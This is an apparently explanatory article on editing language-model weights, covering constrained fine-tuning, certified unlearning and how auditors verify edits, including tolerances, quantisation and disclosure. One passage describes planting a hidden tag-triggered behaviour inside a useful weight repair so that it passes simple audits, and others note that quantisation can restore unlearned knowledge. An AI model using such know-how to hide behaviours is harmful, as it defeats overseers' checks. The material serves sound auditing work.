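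A stored gradient also becomes outdated as the weights move. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the same loss. Ten steps perpendicular to one stored gradient, each a tenth of the initial distance from the minimum, double the loss. Recomputing the gradient before every step, and moving by a tenth of the current distance each time, limits the rise to about 10%.

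OGPSA works well in practice for a method that blocks so few directions. The main tests used two reference gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, in models with billions of weights. Supervised safety training followed by DPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score from 67.3 to 43.3, but only to 57.7 with OGPSA. The model was somewhat less safe with OGPSA, scoring 94.5 instead of 99.9 on one set of harmful requests. Across ten tests of safety and ability, OGPSA raised the average relative gain from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

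Refreshing the reference gradients also mattered. Under DPO without OGPSA, Qwen2.5's accuracy on short factual questions fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. With OGPSA, it was 3.4% when Sun, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the gradients every five steps, but 1.5% when they never recomputed them.

Ma and colleagues give a stronger warning. They split the change in an old task's loss into four parts:

1. the change predicted by the stored gradient;
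2. the difference between the sampled loss and the loss that matters;
3. the change in the gradient since it was stored;
4. the effect of curvature over a whole step.

A projection controls only the first. One study trained models to label the sentiment of texts with codes, and required that no update increase the old loss according to the stored gradient. All 8,192 updates in one experiment met this condition, but the Mistral 7B runs kept only about 4% of the 23 old answers that the model had given correctly before training.

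In a later experiment, projecting the gradient before Adam preserved 97.8% of those answers, while projecting Adam's step preserved 7.1%. Mixing in some old examples also preserved 97.8%. On 120 further prompts, the three methods preserved 54.6%, 3.7% and 74.0%, respectively. Chavan and colleagues reported an apparently contrary result, that projecting Adam's step worked better, but they used a very different constraint. Subspace Tuning blocks most directions in each matrix, whereas the constraint here only limits movement along one gradient, so Adam's step can still do damage in other directions. Projecting before Adam also changes its running averages, and therefore all its later steps.

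### Guarantees from noise

Gradient training can also provide a statistical guarantee that needs no protected keys. Suppose someone asks a developer to remove their data from a model. Certified unlearning requires the result to be nearly indistinguishable from that of a procedure that never used the data. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define this with two parameters, ε and δ. For every set O of possible final weights,

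Pr(unlearned weights in O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(reference weights in O) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 the two distributions are identical. At the values used in the experiments, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the probability of any outcome can differ by a factor of about 2.7, plus a tiny allowance. Here the reference procedure trains without the data and then applies the same unlearning steps.

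Their method fine-tunes the model on the remaining data with noise. It first limits the length of the weight vector to C₀. At each step it limits the length of the gradient to C₁ and adds random Gaussian noise to every weight. The noise gradually hides which model the process started from. With T steps of size γ, the guarantee holds if the noise has variance

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

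The best number of steps is C₀/(γC₁), since taking more requires more noise at each step. The theorem makes no assumptions about the loss or about how the developer trained the original model.

A one-shot edit can meet the same definition by limiting the weights and adding enough noise all at once. Koloskova and colleagues used this as a baseline, but the iterative method is better in this case because it spreads the noise over many steps and needs much less at each step.

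Unlike dᵀW′ = 0, the guarantee also survives later fine-tuning that doesn't use the deleted data, because processing two nearly indistinguishable models in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. However, the guarantee covers data, not behaviour, so a model may still do something harmful that it learned from other examples. A 2026 survey of unlearning, also titled *SoK* but unrelated to the earlier survey of robustness, derives a limit on how easily small weight changes can bring back forgotten content after certified unlearning.

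The main drawback is lost accuracy. Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. In one run on the larger network, which classifies small photographs, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then overtook retraining from scratch within about one pass through the data. It reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% in 23 passes, compared with 30.

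This head start probably did not come from what the original network had learned. That run halved the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the original weights had shrunk to about a billionth of their size. The noise added at each step had a typical length of 0.25 × √20,000, or about 35, while the starting weights had a length of at most 20. The result must have been close to a random network. The length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights, which makes the method hard to apply to large models.

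Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, saw the same collapse in a small vision transformer. Noisy fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. They explain that a guarantee covering every starting point lowers accuracy so much because it requires a trained model and a random one to end up almost indistinguishable after the same number of steps. If the trained model reliably ended up accurate, the random one would too, and the procedure would train a model from scratch just as fast.

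Their solution divides the weight space into perpendicular blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, which disturbs fewer weights at each step. It also replaces the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate of how far apart models trained with and without the deleted data usually are. The proof still gives a guarantee with parameters ε and δ, but the guarantee now depends on that estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs. Deleting one class of photographs took 0.85 minutes and left accuracy at 83.4%, compared with 46 minutes and 86.1% for retraining.

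### Training against a proven bound

Certified training builds bound propagation into the loss, and its simplest form uses interval bounds. Gradient steps lower the proven upper bound on the unwanted output until that bound is zero or less, which proves that the behaviour is absent throughout the region.

The earlier network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6 with x between 0 and 1, has a largest output of −0.1 but an interval limit of 0.4. If we train only the constant, in steps of 0.1, each step lowers the limit by 0.1. After four steps the constant is −1.0 and the limit is zero, so the proof succeeds, but the largest true output has dropped to −0.5. The original network already met the requirement, and training was needed only because the interval limit was too crude to prove it.

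The same looseness can reduce accuracy in larger networks, though training may also find weights that give tighter bounds. For language models, a proof covering even a single changed word would also need a far larger region than the one Uddin and colleagues certified for their softmax transformer.

### What a formula still adds

Unconstrained fine-tuning offers none of these guarantees in advance. Anyone with the protected keys can calculate ΔK₀ after training, but training doesn't force it to be zero. A developer could then replace Δ with ΔP, which satisfies the constraint exactly but may remove part of what the model learned.

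The main advantage of a formula over constrained training is that it gives an edit known to be the smallest that meets the conditions, or shows that no edit can meet them, as when a new key is a combination of protected ones. The multilingual safety edit is also the best change of a chosen rank for its objective. Training can limit the rank with LoRA, but finishing a run doesn't prove that the result is the best change of that rank.

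A formula also makes the result easy to recompute, because the same inputs give the same Δ apart from rounding. The result of training, by contrast, depends on the path the optimizer took. This reproducibility allowed Sugawara and Okada to prove that their merged edit matched a single editor's edit.

These advantages apply only to objectives that a formula can solve. Fact edits need a target vector for each key, but nobody knows in advance which vectors at which layers would make a model refuse well over a whole conversation. NSPO needs only a score for each finished answer, which training uses to adjust the layers together. Its results also weaken the case that null-space constraints are too restrictive for safety. Adapting AlphaEdit to a single layer of Llama 2 barely increased refusals, whereas NSPO halved harmful answers on SORRY-Bench under a similar, approximate constraint. The comparison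 is only suggestive because the models and tests differ, but it points to the single-layer formula, more than the constraint, as the limitation.

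## What can an outside auditor check?

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after an edit can check most of the algebraic guarantees with ordinary matrix arithmetic, without trusting the developer. It is harder to decide how close to zero a result must be to pass, and what to conclude about the model if it passes.

### The audit step by step

Suppose a developer says an edit has removed the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from one matrix. As in the earlier example, the original matrix is W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and the edited one is W′ = [[1.28, −0.48], [−0.96, 0.36]].

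1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones. Here Δ = [[−0.72, −0.48], [−0.96, −0.64]].
2. List every matrix, bias and normalisation scale that changed, and compare the list with what the developer announced. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, count a matrix as changed if the norm of the difference is more than 10⁻⁸ of the norm of the original, which excludes numerical noise.
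3. Find the rank and norm of each change from its singular values. Here they are 1.44 and 0, so the change has rank one. Its norm equals ‖Wᵀd‖, as it should for complete removal.
4. Measure the remaining projection, dᵀW′, which is (0, 0) here. If the developer claims that the whole residual stream is free of d, repeat this for everything that writes to the stream.
5. If the edit is meant to preserve other outputs, compute ΔK₀. For the earlier fact edit r(0, 1.25) and the protected key (1, 0), the result is zero. Then run both models on the protected prompts, because edits to earlier layers may have moved the keys.
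6. Recompute the edit from the disclosed data and code, and subtract the result from Δ. If the remainder is larger than rounding can explain, the developer has made some other change too.

The last step is important because a small edit with a measured benefit can also add a second behaviour. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, started from a repair that a language model had written into a smaller model's weights. The repair changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the smaller model's accuracy in mathematics from 7.7% to 51.5%. Mendoza-Smith then gave the weights that the repair had changed new values, so that the model also began its answer with a fixed phrase when a prompt contained a particular tag. The phrase appeared for 94.7% of prompts with the tag and for none of 283 prompts without it, and accuracy in mathematics was 50.5%.

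An auditor who checked only the list of changed weights and the mathematics score would have found nothing wrong. The auditor couldn't have checked the original repair by recomputing it either, because no formula produced it. In a complete directional edit, W and d determine every entry of Δ, which leaves less room for an undetected problem. There is more room in a fact edit because the developer also chooses the new value, a vector with thousands of entries.

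### Setting a tolerance

Stored weights rarely satisfy these identities exactly because they are rounded, so an auditor who required exact zeros would reject an edit made as claimed. The bfloat16 format keeps 8 significant bits, so the values next to a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, as Singh (2026) explains in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*. Rounding can therefore move a weight by up to |w|/256. In the example, rounding leaves the projection of about −0.0008 noted earlier and gives Δ a second singular value of about 0.0009, so the change technically has rank two.

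But a tolerance that is too loose can let a false claim pass. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, rounding leaves each column of W′ with a projection onto d of at most 1/256 of the column's length. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a column unrelated to d typically has a projection of about 1/64 of its length before the edit. A developer could therefore remove three quarters of the component along d, claim to have removed all of it, and typically stay within the worst-case limit.

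In practice, most rounding errors cancel, so the typical remainder is closer to 1/40,000 of the column's length. The auditor can find a suitable tolerance by computing the exact edit in high precision, rounding it to the delivered format and measuring the remainder.

The auditor should also run the check in high precision. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026) multiplies together 46 matrices that should each preserve all lengths and angles. The product deviates from this property by 0.000015 in 32-bit arithmetic, but by 0.006 in float16 and 0.051 in bfloat16. A claim with no margin can fail even in very precise arithmetic. Uddin and colleagues constructed one that their solver proved but that the running program violated by about 10⁻¹⁶.

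### Quantisation

Many people run models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantisation. A standard method, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounds each weight in a group to the nearest multiple of

step = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of bits. For the edited matrix and 4 bits, the step is 1.28/8 = 0.16, so the entry 0.36 becomes 0.32. For the input (1, 1), the projection onto d is then −0.032, about 40 times the error from bfloat16, though still small compared with the original 2.0.

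Quantisation can also undo an edit. If the quantised values are 0.1 apart, a change from 0.32 to 0.27 disappears because both round to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient-based unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), 8 bits are often enough to capture such small changes.

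Those results don't cover closed-form edits, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Making an edit as small as possible, which is usually an advantage, increases the risk that quantisation will erase it. An auditor can report the share of edited weights that still differ from the originals after quantisation, a measure that *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) calls the Bin-Change Fraction. The auditor also needs to repeat the projection and leakage checks on the quantised weights, since the surviving changes may no longer satisfy the original conditions.

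Two deployments with identical weight files can still behave differently. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, point out that a company can round the activations, or the attention keys and values that a model stores while generating text, without changing the weights. An audit of a deployed model therefore has to specify the number formats of these values, as well as the weights.

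### What the developer has to disclose

The original weights are the most important thing to disclose. Without them, the auditor can test whether dᵀW′ = 0, but can't determine which weights changed or by how much.

An auditor can work out the direction d from the weight change Δ, even if the developer doesn't disclose it, because every column of a directional edit is a multiple of d. In the example, the columns of Δ are −1.2d and −0.8d. The auditor can then find the strength α by comparing dᵀΔ with dᵀW. But the auditor can't tell from the weights what d represents, so the developer also has to disclose the examples used to estimate d.

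For a fact edit, the auditor needs the protected keys K₀. If the underlying texts are confidential, the developer can disclose the matrix C = K₀K₀ᵀ instead, because the squared leakage is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. This trace is only a total over all the keys, so the auditor could miss a large change to one key. The auditor also can't confirm that C came from the stated texts. Without either K₀ or C, the auditor can still measure ‖Δk‖ for keys from other prompts. That shows how much the edit affects those prompts, but not whether the developer kept the promise about the protected keys.

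To recompute the edit, an auditor needs the data, the code and any random choices. For ROME, these include the random texts used to compute the key and the result of the search for the new value. If the developer discloses only the final vectors, the auditor can confirm that the formula was applied correctly, but not that the vectors came from the stated procedure.

### The same steps after fine-tuning

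The auditor can make all the same measurements on a fine-tuned model, but often has no stated result to compare them with.

| Check | Analytic edit | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed matrices | Those announced | Those with a LoRA addition | Usually most of the model |
| Rank of each change | Set by the formula | At most the chosen rank, apart from rounding | No stated value |
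| Projection onto d | (1 − α) times the original | No stated value | No stated value |
| Leakage on K₀ | Zero or a stated bound | No stated value unless training was constrained | No stated value unless training was constrained |
| Recomputation | Same result apart from rounding | Requires repeating the training | Requires repeating the training |

Unchanged weights are harder to interpret after fine-tuning. Singh examined 40 fine-tuned versions of a robot-control model, with the trained weights stored in bfloat16. In the matrices sampled, a median of 22% of the weights were identical to the originals, even though every weight in those matrices had been trained. In bfloat16, any update smaller than |w|/512 is lost to rounding. An unchanged weight may therefore have been trained without effect, rather than deliberately protected.

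An auditor can repeat a training run, but the result may depend on the hardware. When Singh repeated six runs with the same random seeds, code and type of GPU, each repeat had the same outcome as the original on at least 498 of 500 test attempts. Repeating another run on a different type of GPU changed its success rate from 52.2% to 48.2%. An auditor would have to pay to repeat the training and then decide whether such a difference had an innocent cause.

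### What BlockCert's certificates bound

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) packages similar checks so that a program can repeat them. It copies a transformer's layers into a simple format and issues a certificate showing how closely each copy matches the original. The certificate records the largest error for any token, the share of tokens with an error below a threshold, and a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file does). A verifier recomputes the errors and compares the hashes. Copying five layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

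The certificates cover only the prompts used to make them. For TinyLlama, these were either four short prompts with 90 tokens in total or a more varied set of ten with 251. Under the usual policy, a layer can pass even if up to 6% of the tokens exceed the error threshold.

Andric also proves a bound on the whole model's error and formalises it in the proof checker Lean. Suppose layer i has an error of at most εᵢ for every input, and layer j increases the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most Lⱼ. The final error is then at most the sum, over all layers i, of εᵢ times the product of Lⱼ for every later layer j. But the certificates establish εᵢ only for the tested tokens. The estimated factors are also so large that the bound is useless in practice. They range from about 160,000 to 600,000 for five TinyLlama layers, and six layers with a factor of 160,000 would multiply an error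 by more than 10³¹.

In a demonstration, Andric reduced the output of one TinyLlama MLP to 33% of its original size. On the test prompts, this changed that layer's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final activations by up to 42.23. The edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. The certificate can be accurate even though the edited model didn't refuse the other nine harmful requests.

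Uddin and colleagues object that such a bound shows how far the outputs moved, "not what the behavior became". In their networks, a skill is active when its output is above zero. A drop from 10 to 1 therefore leaves the skill active, while a much smaller drop from 0.1 to −0.1 could remove a skill the developer wanted to keep.

An auditor can combine a movement bound with the original margin to prove that an edit preserved a skill. If the skill's output was at least 5 on every listed prompt and moved by at most 2, the output is still at least 3, so the skill is still active on all of them. A small bound can also prove that an unwanted behaviour survives, but no upper bound on movement can prove that it is gone.

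### Keeping the checker small

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the developer can do the difficult work and leave the auditor a simple program to run. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this idea with certificates written as Lean proofs. Lean's small core program can check them, so the auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them. The auditor can first compare a hash to confirm which data the certificate refers to. The next steps are to check the proof, list its assumptions, reject it if any are undeclared, and confirm that the certified output matches the system's actual response. This takes about a second and needs fewer than 100 lines of code besides Lean.

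These certificates cover only the computations around the model, such as whether a file operation proposed by an AI agent meets a list of conditions, so the auditor doesn't need the model's weights. Auditing a weight edit does require the weights, but the audit could have the same structure. The developer would supply the hashes of both weight files, the direction, the number format and the tolerance, and the auditor would run a short program that multiplies matrices.

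Koomullil sorts assumptions into four groups: Lean's own axioms, standard mathematics that Lean's library doesn't yet contain in the required form, cryptographic assumptions, and human or machine judgements about language. For a weight edit, the assumption that d represents refusal belongs in the last group. Listing it separately prevents a reader from mistaking it for something the proof established.

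In one of Koomullil's experiments, a checker with formally proved rules blocked 67% of the unsafe file operations inserted into an agent's work, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. No proof was wrong, but the rules were incomplete, so the remaining third got through.

### What an edit gives away

The weights that allow an audit can also reveal what a developer wanted to remove. Deng and colleagues compared the original and edited weights of image and video generators, without knowing which concepts had been erased or by what method. From a list of 1,000 object names, their technique identified the complete set of erased concepts in every Stable Diffusion v1.5 model edited with UCE, a closed-form method, and in an average of 98% of those edited with ESD, which uses gradient training. The risk is therefore not specific to closed-form edits.

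The risk is greatest when the list is sensitive, for example if it names people who asked a company to stop its model from depicting them. An attacker could also use the list to choose which concepts to try to recover. A developer can limit the risk by giving the original weights only to the auditor, but this doesn't work if the edit started from a public model. The auditor could also use the technique to look for erased concepts that the developer hadn't disclosed.

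### What the auditor may sign

The following table applies the checks to claims that a developer might want an auditor to confirm.

| Claim | May the auditor sign it? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Only the listed matrices changed | Yes | Comparing the complete files settles it |
| This matrix writes nothing along d | Yes, within a stated tolerance | The matrix product shows it for every input |
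| The layer's outputs for these exact keys changed by at most this amount | Yes, within a stated tolerance | ΔK₀ gives the change for each key |
| The residual stream never has a component along d | With conditions | Every matrix and bias that writes to the stream must pass, including any later scaling |
| The disclosed formula produced this edit | With conditions | All its inputs must be available, and the recomputed edit must match |
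| The answers to these prompts are unchanged | With conditions | The software, number formats and generation settings must be fixed |
| The quantised model has the same property | With conditions | The auditor must repeat the check on the quantised model |
| The output meets a specification throughout this region | With conditions | A sound verifier must prove it with a margin larger than the rounding error |
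| The direction d is the model's only route to refusal | No | The algebra doesn't show what d represents or exclude other routes |
| The edit has no other effect on behaviour | No | A small change and good test scores can hide a second behaviour |
| A language model will never show the behaviour for any prompt | No | Finite black-box tests can't establish it, and current proofs cover only small networks or narrow regions |
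| The property will survive any later fine-tuning | No | Later training can change the weights again |
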